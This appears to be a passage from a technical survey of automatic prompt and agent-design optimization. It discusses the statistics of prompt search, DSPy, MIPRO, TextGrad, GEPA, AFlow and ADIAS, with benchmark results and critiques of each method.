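A search can also fail to find better wording when it exists. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write system prompts for another copy whose weights stayed fixed. This raised the score on IFBench, a test of following strict formatting and content rules, from 35.0 to 39.5 percent, and GEPA did about as well. On AIME, a mathematics competition, both methods left the score close to 47 percent.

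Their explanation starts from the differences in score that a search observes between prompts. Suppose it tries *N* prompts on one question and collects *M* answers with each. With *p* for a prompt's true success rate, *r̂* for its measured one and a bar for the average over all *N* prompts, the expected variance of the measured rates is

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\overline{p\,(1-p)}}{M} + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

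The first term is noise from the randomness of the answers. The second is the real difference between prompts, which the search needs to detect. Suppose 16 prompts have success rates close to 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the search collects 30 answers with each. The first term is then about 20 times as large as the second, so luck mostly determines which prompt gets the top score.

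Using more questions reduces the noise, but on AIME it also shrinks the real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one problem often hurts on another. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on only the two AIME problems where the prompts differed most. The resulting prompt scored 54.0 percent on the next year's competition, compared with 47.0 for the original model. The result depended heavily on the choice of problems. Training on another pair gave 50.1 percent, and training on a single problem gave 45.0 in one case. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help across the questions, using fewer training examples made the results worse.

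GEPA therefore failed on AIME because its search missed a better prompt, and the same could be true of some of the null results on stronger models. But the winning AIME prompt mainly got a small model to write out its reasoning at length. Reasoning models already do this, so such a prompt would probably help them less.

### Odd prompts and what they mean for human tuning

The AIME prompt includes a request for a "natural, unfiltered, unstructured, and unedited stream of raw, unoptimized, unpolished, and unformatted thinking". GEPA's prompt for the same model includes formulas for one kind of geometry problem. Few people would write either as general advice on mathematics. A search keeps whatever scores well on its examples, and it doesn't favor short or sensible prompts unless someone adds a penalty. Some of the odd phrases may help, while others may have been in a prompt that scored best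 for other reasons.

Small changes in wording can also affect accuracy in ways that their meaning does not explain. With PaLM 2-L, Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.8 percent for "Let's think step by step" and 60.5 percent for "Let's solve the problem together." An instruction that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored 49.4 percent.

A phrase that works well on one model does not always suit another. A longer version of "Let's think step by step" that APE had found scored 13 points below the original on PaLM 2-L but 1 point above it on text-bison. When Lesort and colleagues moved chess prompts between models, 31 of 49 pairings improved and 16 got worse. The prompt that had helped Flash Lite so much lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt written for Jev, a weak model, improved all seven others. It raised DeepSeek's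 score to 17.6 percent, higher than any search run on DeepSeek itself had reached. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) found that one rewrite had opposite effects on different deployments, and it recommends storing the target's identity with any optimized prompt.

People who tune prompts by intuition therefore have good reason to distrust their sense that one phrasing "sounds better" to the model. A few successful trials don't confirm it either, as the letting agency's 20 messages show. Human judgement is more useful for the content of a prompt, such as the agency's rule about tenants locked out at night, which a model cannot know unless someone writes it down or labels an example. Changing models calls for a new comparison with the plain prompt, because additions that helped one model can harm another. In the chess study, one method of adding solved examples raised Flash Lite's score by 6 points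 and lowered Luna's by more than 8.

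## Compiling pipelines made of several model calls

Many scaffolds call a model several times for one task, with a different prompt for each call. A pipeline for the document questions in the first section could have two calls. In the first, the model writes a search query. The program then runs the search, and in the second call the model answers the question from the passages it returns. The methods for single prompts do not apply directly, because the grader usually scores only the final answer.

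### One score for several prompts

Suppose the question asks for the population of the archipelago and the pipeline gives that of the parish. The query may have named only the parish, or the search may have found the right passage and the second step copied the wrong figure from it. The score is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show which step failed. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is the credit-assignment problem. A developer could avoid it by writing the right query for every question, but that is a lot of work, and several queries may be equally good.

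The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten candidate prompts for each step, a two-step pipeline has 100 combinations and a four-step pipeline has 10,000. Testing the steps separately would take fewer tests, but the prompts depend on one another. A better query prompt may leave the score unchanged while the answering step still returns the wrong figure, and a search that tests one change at a time would then discard the better prompt. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tried such a search and found it much slower than the alternatives and no more effective.

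### Worked examples from the pipeline's own runs

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, proposed that a compiler should produce the prompts, much as an ordinary compiler turns readable code into machine instructions. In DSPy, the programmer declares each step's inputs and outputs, for instance "context, question -> search_query", and connects the steps with ordinary Python code. The programmer also supplies a grader and some example tasks. An optimizer then fills in the rest of each prompt, which in the first version of DSPy mostly meant adding worked examples. The programmer can recompile the same program when switching to another model.

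A worked example for the query step needs a question and a good query, but the search set contains only questions and final answers. Bootstrapping gets the missing queries from the pipeline. The optimizer runs the pipeline on the search set, records the input and output of every step, and keeps the traces whose final answers the grader accepts. If the pipeline gets the archipelago question right, its query goes into a worked example for the first step and its answer goes into one for the second. The optimizer then tries different selections of these examples and keeps the one with the best score.

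Bootstrapping assigns credit crudely, because it credits every step of a successful run. A bad query can still lead to a correct answer if the model happened to know the figure, and the query then becomes an example for later runs to copy. Choosing among selections of examples by score offers some protection. Bootstrapping also needs a pipeline that succeeds at least occasionally. For harder tasks, a stronger model or an already compiled version of the pipeline can produce the traces.

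Khattab and colleagues tested a pipeline with two rounds of searching on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia articles. With GPT-3.5, it answered 31.2 percent of the test questions when the prompts contained randomly chosen questions and answers, and 39.6 percent when they contained bootstrapped examples. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, prompts with bootstrapped reasoning scored 72.9 percent, about the same as the 72.4 percent for prompts with reasoning written by people.

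The simplest GSM8K program prompted GPT-3.5 for only an answer, with no separate field for reasoning. Two rounds of bootstrapping raised its score from 25.2 to 61.7 percent. Khattab and colleagues inspected the compiled prompts and found that the examples led the model to reason inside the answer field. This was compatible with the grading, which used only the last number.

### Choosing combinations from past scores

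DSPy's first optimizers could not rewrite the instructions of a pipeline with several prompts. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added this ability with MIPRO, which writes all its candidates first and then searches for the best combination.

MIPRO begins by bootstrapping several sets of worked examples for each step. An optimizer model then uses summaries of the data and the pipeline's code, along with some successful traces, to write several instructions for each step. In its most thorough setting, the later version MIPROv2 produces 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each step. If each step can use any instruction with any set of examples, a four-step pipeline has about 11 billion combinations.

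No search could test that many, so MIPRO uses a statistical model, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, to choose which to try. In each trial, it runs one combination on a small random batch of tasks and records the score. The estimator compares the choices common in high-scoring combinations with those common in low-scoring ones to pick the next combination. Suppose the seventh query instruction has appeared in six trials, each with a different answering instruction, and five of them scored well. MIPRO will then try that instruction more often, even though nobody has graded the queries it produces. At regular intervals, MIPRO takes the combination with the best average score so far and runs it on the whole search set. At the end, it returns the best of these fully tested combinations.

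The experiments used Llama-3-8B as the target model and mostly GPT-3.5 as the optimizer model. The table gives test scores for four of the seven tasks. In HoVer, the pipeline must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. The "conditional" version of HotpotQA requires a different answer format for people, dates, places and so on.

| Task | Seed | Instructions only | Examples only | Both |
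|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotpotQA, conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

On most tasks, worked examples helped more than new instructions. The exception was conditional HotpotQA, whose rules are hard to convey in a few examples. In the heart disease task, the seed prompt gave no criteria for a diagnosis, and the optimizer model could not infer them well enough to write them down.

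The statistical model can only choose from the candidates that MIPRO wrote at the start. If all 18 query instructions share a flaw, they may all score badly, but MIPRO does not use the scores to write a better one.

### Passing criticism backwards

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to credit assignment, modelled on backpropagation, which is used in training neural networks. Backpropagation starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards, calculating how much each weight contributed. TextGrad also works backwards through a pipeline, but passes on written criticism instead of numbers.

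In the archipelago example, the first model call produces a criticism of the final answer: "This is the population of the parish, not the archipelago." A second call takes the passages, the answer and this criticism, and returns a suggested change to the passages, such as covering the whole archipelago. Further calls turn this into a criticism of the query, which named only the parish, and then of the prompt that produced the query. A last call rewrites that prompt. Each round needs at most one call for every connection between two pieces of text, plus the rewriting calls.

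The rule resembles the chain rule of calculus. In backpropagation, the effect of a quantity *v* on the final error *L* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\sum_{w}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial v}$$

where the sum covers every later quantity *w* that depends directly on *v*. TextGrad replaces this with

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\bigcup_{w}\nabla\!\left(v,\,w,\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)$$

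Here *v* and *w* are pieces of text, and ∇ is a model call that takes both texts and the criticism of *w*, and returns a criticism of *v* that explains how to improve it. The symbol ∪ means that TextGrad collects the resulting criticisms.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their gradients as a metaphor, and comparing the two formulas shows where it fails. Numerical effects can be added, so if *v* affects the error by +0.3 along one path and −0.2 along another, its total effect is +0.1. Criticisms can't be added this way, only collected. If one is that the answers are too long and another is that they lack detail, the optimizer model has to reconcile them without knowing which matters more.

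A real derivative also depends on the other inputs to the same step. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) points out that TextGrad ignores the other inputs when it criticizes one. If a step receives an accurate passage and a faulty summary, TextGrad may suggest changes to the passage when only the summary needs them.

According to *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026), criticisms in long pipelines can grow as they pass back through the steps, until they exceed the model's context or bury the important point. Shortening them removes detail, so the earliest steps may receive only generic advice. The paper reports that these problems can begin with as few as 10 to 20 steps.

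TextGrad can still be useful. On one set of reasoning questions, its rewritten prompt raised accuracy from 77.8 to 91.9 percent. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* also found that methods of this type often improve performance.

### How GEPA edits a pipeline

GEPA also relies on written feedback, but it does not pass criticism from step to step. The optimizer model reads the trace of a whole run and rewrites one prompt. Agrawal and colleagues divide the search set into feedback tasks, which the optimizer model may read, and selection tasks, which only provide scores. The seed pipeline is the first candidate, and each round then goes as follows:

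1. GEPA picks an existing candidate as the parent.
2. It picks one step of the pipeline to edit, taking the steps in rotation.
3. It runs the parent on three feedback tasks and collects the traces, the scores and any comments from the grader.
4. The optimizer model reads all this and writes a new prompt for the chosen step.
5. GEPA runs the edited pipeline on the same three tasks and drops the edit unless the score improves.
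6. If the score does improve, GEPA runs the new candidate on all the selection tasks and adds it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection tasks.

GEPA works on the pipeline's steps in rotation, so it never has to identify which one caused a failure. The optimizer model judges from the trace what the chosen step could have done better, and a test of the whole pipeline then shows whether the edit helped. For HotpotQA, the grader's comments make that judgement much easier because they list the documents the pipeline still had to find at each stage.

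Comments can supply knowledge that the model lacks. In an early experiment, GPT-4o wrote low-level programs for an AMD chip, with up to ten attempts at each. Its programs used an average of 4 percent of the chip's vector-processing capacity. Agrawal and colleagues then let GEPA's feedback include passages from technical manuals that matched the errors. A single prompt from this search raised the average to 27 percent, although GPT-4o had no access to the manuals during the final runs. But the search had used the same tasks, so the result does not show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

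### Why GEPA keeps specialists

GEPA's rule for choosing parents is named after Pareto optimality, the idea that an option is worth keeping if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose a pool contains three candidates, and the grader has scored each on three selection tasks.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.60 |
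| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 0.40 |

A search that always builds on the candidate with the best average would use only A, and a search that keeps the top two would use A and B. Both would discard C, although C is the only candidate that does the third task well.

GEPA finds the best score on each task, shown in bold, and keeps every candidate with at least one best score. Here it keeps A and C and drops B. It then picks a parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each candidate is best, so it picks A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Requiring a best score is stricter than ordinary Pareto optimality, which would also keep B because neither A nor C scores at least as high as B on all three tasks. When several candidates tie for the best score, as often happens if answers are marked only right or wrong, GEPA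 also removes any candidate that another one matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one.

C might be useful because of one good prompt. Suppose A and C both descend from the seed, whose average is 0.35, and A has a better answering prompt while C has a better query prompt. GEPA's optional merge step looks for pairs that have improved on a common ancestor by editing different steps, and can combine their edited prompts in a new candidate. The merged candidate might do well on all three tasks, but the two prompts could also interfere with each other.

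Under this rule, one lucky run can make a poor candidate look like a specialist, because GEPA runs each candidate only once on each selection task. The rule still improved the seed's score by 12.4 points in a test on four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, compared with 6.1 points for always building on the candidate with the best average and 5.1 for keeping the top four candidates.

### What GEPA gained

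Agrawal and colleagues report that, across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 20, and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. They also report that it beat MIPROv2 by over 10 percentage points.

GRPO changes the model's weights. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Because GRPO requires access to the weights, Agrawal and colleagues made the comparison only with Qwen3 8B. In the table, PUPA tests whether a pipeline can get help from an outside model without revealing a user's personal information, and LiveBench-Math is a set of mathematics problems.

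| Benchmark | Seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA's largest leads over GRPO were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the grader's comments listed the missing documents. GRPO learned only from scores, so part of the gap comes from the extra information GEPA received. On the two mathematics benchmarks, where the system made a single call, GEPA scored less than a point higher than GRPO on one and 6 points lower on the other.

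The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts, compared with GRPO's fixed budget of 24,000. The complete GEPA searches took 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts and averaged 3,936, about a sixth of GRPO's budget. Most of the GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights to save money, but full fine-tuning on a shorter HoVer pipeline left a similar gap.

The claim about MIPROv2 describes the best cases, such as the 12-point lead on AIME. The average lead over MIPROv2 was 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Agrawal and colleagues gave both methods nearly the same number of rollouts, but MIPROv2 did not receive the grader's comments.

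TextGrad did receive them, as far as its format allowed, so comparing against it is a better test of the search method itself. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the seed averaged 53.0, MIPROv2 58.7, TextGrad 59.1 and GEPA 65.2. Adding the merge step raised GEPA's average to 66.4. With Qwen3 8B, the same step lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to merging at the wrong times.

GEPA adds no worked examples, so its results seem to reverse the earlier finding that examples matter more than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues mainly credit newer models, which follow instructions better, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because GEPA also beat MIPROv2 when both used the same model. With GPT-4.1 Mini on HotpotQA, MIPROv2's instructions alone left the score at 38.0 and adding examples raised it to 58.0, while GEPA's instructions reached 69.0. GEPA's optimizer model reads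 failed runs and comments before writing the instructions, which probably made much of the difference. GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which makes every later run cheaper.

### Better feedback and less validation

GEPA uses most of its rollouts on the selection tasks. Trying out an edit takes six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the edited version. If the edit passes, GEPA tests it on every selection task, which takes another 300 rollouts if there are 300 tasks. GEPA's largest budget, 7,051 rollouts on HoVer, would therefore allow at most 23 of these full tests.

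Skipping these tests altogether would be risky, because edits that pass the three-task test often fail to improve the full-test score. Chen and colleagues examined 458 edits that had passed the small test in searches on AIME, LiveBench-Math and IFBench. In the full test, 233 scored higher than their parents, 171 scored lower and the rest scored the same. Many of these edits came from experimental variants of GEPA, but the standard version did only slightly better, with 85 improvements out of 150.

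AdaGEPA, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, is meant to improve the feedback instead. GEPA draws its three feedback tasks in shuffled order. AdaGEPA replaces at most one of them with a task that targets a known weakness of the parent. For example, if a dialogue system often misunderstands what the user wants, the replacement could be a conversation that tests this.

With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, GPT-5.1 as the optimizer model and equal numbers of rollouts, AdaGEPA finished 0.7 to 3.0 points ahead of GEPA on six benchmarks. The scores were averages over only five runs each and came from the selection tasks. When Chen and colleagues repeated the study on one of the dialogue benchmarks with two more sets of runs, AdaGEPA led by 1.8 and 1.6 points halfway through the budget, but the lead had disappeared by the end. Better-chosen feedback may help a search find good prompts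 sooner without leading to better ones. Replacing a task at random did not help.

In October 2026, Zhou and Cheng reduced the number of full tests. Their method builds a pool of 100 candidates using only the three-task test, and any candidate that passes can become a parent. It then runs 20 of the 100 on all the selection tasks and returns the best. A weak edit can still enter the pool, but entry no longer triggers a full test, and one of the edit's descendants may score well.

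Across five benchmarks, this method averaged 45.7 percent with Qwen3.5-9B, while GEPA averaged 43.0 percent with 30 full tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 22.8 and 21.3 percent. For these results, a small neural network chose which candidates to test, based on earlier scores and on how much each prompt differed from those already tested. Choosing at random worked nearly as well with Qwen, averaging 45.2 percent, and won half of the ten comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from the larger pool of candidates.

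GEPA did less well here than in its original evaluation. It beat the starting prompt in only five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama, MIPROv2 had the higher average, at 22.6. Each model had to write its own revisions, and Zhou and Cheng suggest that results may differ between models because some are better at analyzing errors or following the revised instructions.

The new method needs a third fewer rollouts for full tests, but its total saving is less clear, because building a pool of 100 candidates also takes compute and Zhou and Cheng did not match the total budgets. In a separate comparison with 20 full tests for each method, the new method took less time overall in eight of ten cases. The largest saving was on a set of hard reasoning problems with Llama, where it took a little over four hours and GEPA took almost seven and a half.

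## Searching over the structure of an agent

MIPRO and GEPA can rewrite every prompt in a pipeline, but they leave the sequence of steps as the programmer wrote it. If a pipeline retrieves passages once and then answers, better wording cannot add a second retrieval or a step that checks the answer against the passages. A search over structure can add steps like these, add or remove model calls, give the calls different roles, run several in parallel and take a vote, or insert ordinary code that checks an answer before the agent submits it.

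Most of these methods write each candidate as a program. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) argues for this because Python is Turing complete, meaning it can in principle express any computation, so a search over Python programs excludes no possible agent. Language models have also been trained on a lot of code. But even if a good design exists somewhere in the space, a search may not find it in a few dozen attempts.

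### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues named the whole research area Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, and later papers use that name for their own method, Meta Agent Search. The optimizer model, which they call the meta agent, starts with a framework of less than 100 lines that can call the target model and format prompts. It only has to write one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. The search then works as follows:

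1. The program fills an archive with hand-designed agents and their scores. One of these agents reasons step by step, for example, and another criticizes and revises its own answer.
2. The optimizer model reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It then reviews the design twice to make sure that it is new.
3. The program tests the agent on the search set. If the code fails, the optimizer model can try to repair it up to five times.
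4. The program stores the agent and its score in the archive, and the next round begins.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate". Unlike GEPA, the method stores a candidate even if it is not an improvement. The prompt asks for interesting designs as well as high scores, because a weak agent may contain an idea that a later agent can use.

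Hu and colleagues saw this happen on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the agent works out how one grid of cells turns into another. GPT-4 wrote the agents and GPT-3.5 ran them. In the third of 25 rounds, GPT-4 wrote an agent that produced several lines of reasoning, refined them and combined the best. GPT-4 reused this approach in many later designs. The best agent added an elaborate feedback stage, which combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored especially well when they first appeared.

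That agent solved 13.7 percent of the held-out puzzles, compared with 8.0 percent for the best hand-designed agent. The test had only 60 puzzles, and the confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues also ran every agent on the held-out set and reported the three that did best there, so the 13.7 percent figure is somewhat too high.

Separate searches of 30 rounds on four other benchmarks, with the same two models, gave these held-out scores:

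| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt search (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are far larger than the margins of error, while those on MMLU and GPQA are not. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the MMLU and GPQA questions.

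The hand-designed agents may have been easy to beat. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the best of them scored 43.6 percent, and an agent from the MGSM search scored 69.5 percent. But Khattab and colleagues had reached 72.4 percent with GPT-3.5 only by adding human-written worked reasoning to the prompt. The two experiments used different prompts and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A new agent can beat a weak baseline by a wide margin without any mechanism that would surprise an engineer. These scores also don't show that reading the archive helped, since GPT-4 might have done as well by writing 30 designs independently.

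The designs also suited some models better than others. The best ARC agent for GPT-3.5 scored slightly below the hand-designed self-criticism agent with Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. Another of the top three, which used simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement, scored 48.3 percent with Claude Sonnet, while self-criticism scored 39.3 percent. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 needed the elaborate feedback because it was poor at judging its own answers.

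### AFlow and tree search

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) thought that an ever-growing list of past agents was an inefficient guide for the optimizer model. Their method, *AFlow*, narrows the search space and organizes the history as a tree. The search can change the prompts and the code that connects the model calls, but the target model, its randomness setting and the output format stay fixed. The search can also use operators, which are ready-made groups of calls for common jobs. One operator generates several answers and picks among them, another reviews and revises an answer, and others write or test code. A "custom" operator makes a single call with any prompt.

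AFlow explores this space with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in programs that play board games. Each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow instead of a board position, and its children are edited versions of that workflow.

The search begins with an almost empty workflow, which the program runs five times on a fifth of the data. The program keeps the problems whose scores varied most between runs as the search set. This saves money, because running problems that every workflow solves doesn't help compare workflows. However, it probably also removes problems that the starting workflow never solves, and running some of those might have shown that a new mechanism helps.

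**Selection** picks the workflow to edit from the best ones so far and the empty one. If there are *n* of these, with scores *s*, workflow *i* has the probability

$$P(i)=\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp\big(\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})\big)}$$

The first term gives every workflow an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. AFlow sets *λ* to 0.2 and *α* to 0.4. Suppose two workflows score 60 and 58 percent and the empty one scores 50. With scores in percentage points, the probabilities are about 61, 31 and 8 percent. Most of the empty workflow's 8 percent comes from the first term, so the search can start afresh in any round if its best line of designs stops improving. If the scores ran from 0 to 1 instead, all three probabilities would be close to a third.

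In the **expansion** step, the optimizer model creates a child of the chosen workflow by making one change to it, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt. To choose the change, the model reads the workflow, examples of its answers beside the expected ones, and a list of earlier edits to the workflow and whether each helped.

**Evaluation** runs the child five times on the search set and records the average score and its spread. The repeated runs use more compute each round but reduce the chance that a workflow that scored well by luck will misdirect the search.

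**Backpropagation** passes the result back up the tree, and is unrelated to the method of the same name for training neural networks. In a game-playing program, this step updates the estimated value of every position on the path. AFlow instead adds the edit and its effect to the parent's list, so that the optimizer model will not repeat a failed edit if the search returns to that parent. It also adds the child's score to the global record used for selection. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the average of the best scores stops rising.

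In a search on GSM8K, rounds 2 and 3 added operators, and rounds 8 and 10 improved prompts. Round 5 lowered the score by adding a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning about them. Round 14 added a step to rephrase each problem, but its prompt overemphasized discounts and the score fell again. Both changes stayed on side branches of the search tree.

### What AFlow gained, and at what cost

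AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks of question answering, programming and mathematics, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimizer model and GPT-4o-mini as the target. The best hand-designed method, which takes a vote among five answers, averaged 76.0, and a single plain call to the model averaged 72.8. Zhang and colleagues report relative improvements of 5.7 percent (4.3 points) over hand-designed methods and 19.5 percent (13.1 points) over ADAS.

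ADAS averaged 67.2 in this comparison, less than the plain call. A search can therefore return a scaffold that does worse than having none, at least when a competing team runs it.

AFlow's best-known claim is that its workflows let smaller models beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55 percent of its inference cost. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it is more accurate to say that the smaller models matched a plain GPT-4o call for much less money. In the published scores, GPT-4o solved 93.9 percent of the problems with a plain call, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V2.5 each solved 94.7 percent with the workflow AFlow had found for them. The test used four-fifths of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the smaller models' lead amounts to about one problem. GPT-4o also improved, to 96.2 percent, when it used GPT-4o-mini's workflow.

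The 4.55 percent covers running a finished workflow but not searching for it. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a 20-round AFlow search cost about 44 dollars. That is cheap for a workflow that will run thousands of times, but *FlowSteer* (2026) notes that the search can become expensive as workflows grow more complex.

The operators may matter less than the rest of the method. Without them, AFlow still reached 93.1 percent on GSM8K, and its search produced its own way of combining several answers. But GPT-4o-mini scored 92.7 percent with a plain call, so GSM8K left little room for any method to improve the score.

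### Modules, graphs and a design for each query

*Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three other methods, which restrict the search space in different ways, in its survey of earlier work.

AgentSquare divides an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. It searches for the best combination by evolving modules and swapping them between agents. Ten versions of each module would give 10,000 possible agents. Because every agent has the same four types of module, a search could pair one agent's memory with another's planner without rewriting the rest.

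GPTSwarm represents a group of agents as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as a model call, and whose edges carry text from one node to another. GPTSwarm uses reinforcement learning to adjust the edge weights, so connections that tend to appear in successful runs become more likely. It can also improve the operations at the nodes. Zhang and colleagues chose code over graphs for AFlow partly because a plain graph has no natural way to express a condition, such as running a second search only if the first finds nothing.

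MaAS trains an "agentic supernet", a distribution over many possible workflows, and draws a workflow from it for each query instead of searching for a single best design. A simple question might get one model call, while a difficult one might get several agents and a final check. This could save money on easy queries, but the system has to estimate what a query needs before trying to answer it.

### Narrow and wide design spaces

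A wide design space contains every agent in a narrower one, so its best agent is at least as good as the narrower space's best. But a search that can test only ten candidates may do better in the narrower space, where a larger share of the candidates work. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between expressiveness and searchability, and compares methods that can edit different amounts of the agent.

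SkillOpt edits only a document of advice. Agentic Harness Engineering, or AHE, edits a predefined set of components, including prompts, tools and memory. Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, can rewrite the whole program, and DGM-Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes its edits. ADIAS can rewrite the whole program too, but it organizes the search around a list of recurring failures.

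Each entry in the ADIAS list of failures has a priority, supporting evidence from traces and a record of past repair attempts. An entry counts as fixed once the failure has been absent for two consecutive evaluations, and it reopens if the failure recurs. In each round, the optimizer model chooses a few failures to work on, picks the earlier candidate that offers the best starting point for repairing them, and edits at most three components.

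DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both the model inside the agent and the optimizer that edited the agent. Each search ran for ten rounds of 15 practice tasks. In Tau-Bench, the agent serves simulated shop customers, following the shop's policies and changing its records. The main test used only return requests. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text. Token counts in the table are in millions and cover diagnosing failures and editing the agent, but not the agent's own runs.

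| Method | Tau-Bench returns | Tokens | ALFWorld | Tokens | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed agent | 75.0 | none | 70.9 | none | 52.2 |
| SkillOpt | 12.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.4 |
| AHE | 56.2 | 4.4 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 53.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 43.8 | 3.1 | 59.7 | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 59.4 | 4.7 | 69.4 | 3.2 | 62.6 |
| ADIAS | 81.3 | 8.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 78.4 |

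SkillOpt's zero on ALFWorld shows the limit of editing text. The tasks require an agent to remember where it has been and what it is carrying, but the starting agent had no memory, and written advice could not add one. The result depends on that starting point, since advice might have helped the hand-designed agent, which already had a memory.

AHE could add a memory, and it beat both Meta-Harness and DGM-Hyperagents on ALFWorld despite having less freedom. DGM-Hyperagents' score of 76.0 on TextCraft, a game about crafting objects, is better evidence of a higher ceiling than its ALFWorld performance, which Jiang and colleagues cite. AHE scored 35.0 on TextCraft.

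TextCraft also shows why free code search is difficult. One recurring failure came from the command "get quartz", which is invalid because the game requires a quantity, as in "get 1 quartz". Jiang and colleagues ran a version of ADIAS that had the full archive of candidates, traces and diagnoses but no list of failures. It kept adjusting the prompts and command selection of its two best candidates but never found the missing number. Ordinary ADIAS identified the faulty command and added code to correct it.

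A search that can edit the whole agent can also produce one that is too specialized. All the ALFWorld searches developed agents only on tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it away. Meta-Harness scored 83.3 percent on new tasks of this type but 59.7 percent on the full test, which includes other household jobs. DGM-Hyperagents fell from 83.3 to 69.4 percent. ADIAS, which can edit the agent's code just as freely, rose from 86.7 to 94.0 percent. The cleaning test had only 30 tasks, but the size of the two drops suggests that some of the code in those agents worked only for cleaning.

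### How much of ADIAS's lead is solid

On Tau-Bench returns, ADIAS beat the hand-designed agent by two tasks out of 32. A larger test on the full range of retail requests gives stronger evidence. ADIAS scored 81.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 73.7 to 87.7) and the hand-designed agent scored 68.7 percent (59.7 to 76.5), a difference of 13.0 points (4.4 to 21.7). On ALFWorld, ADIAS beat AHE by 15.7 points (9.0 to 23.1).

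These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test tasks, but a second search might have produced a different agent, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld searches three times. ADIAS averaged 93.3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, while Meta-Harness averaged 54.7 percent with a standard deviation of 19.2 points.

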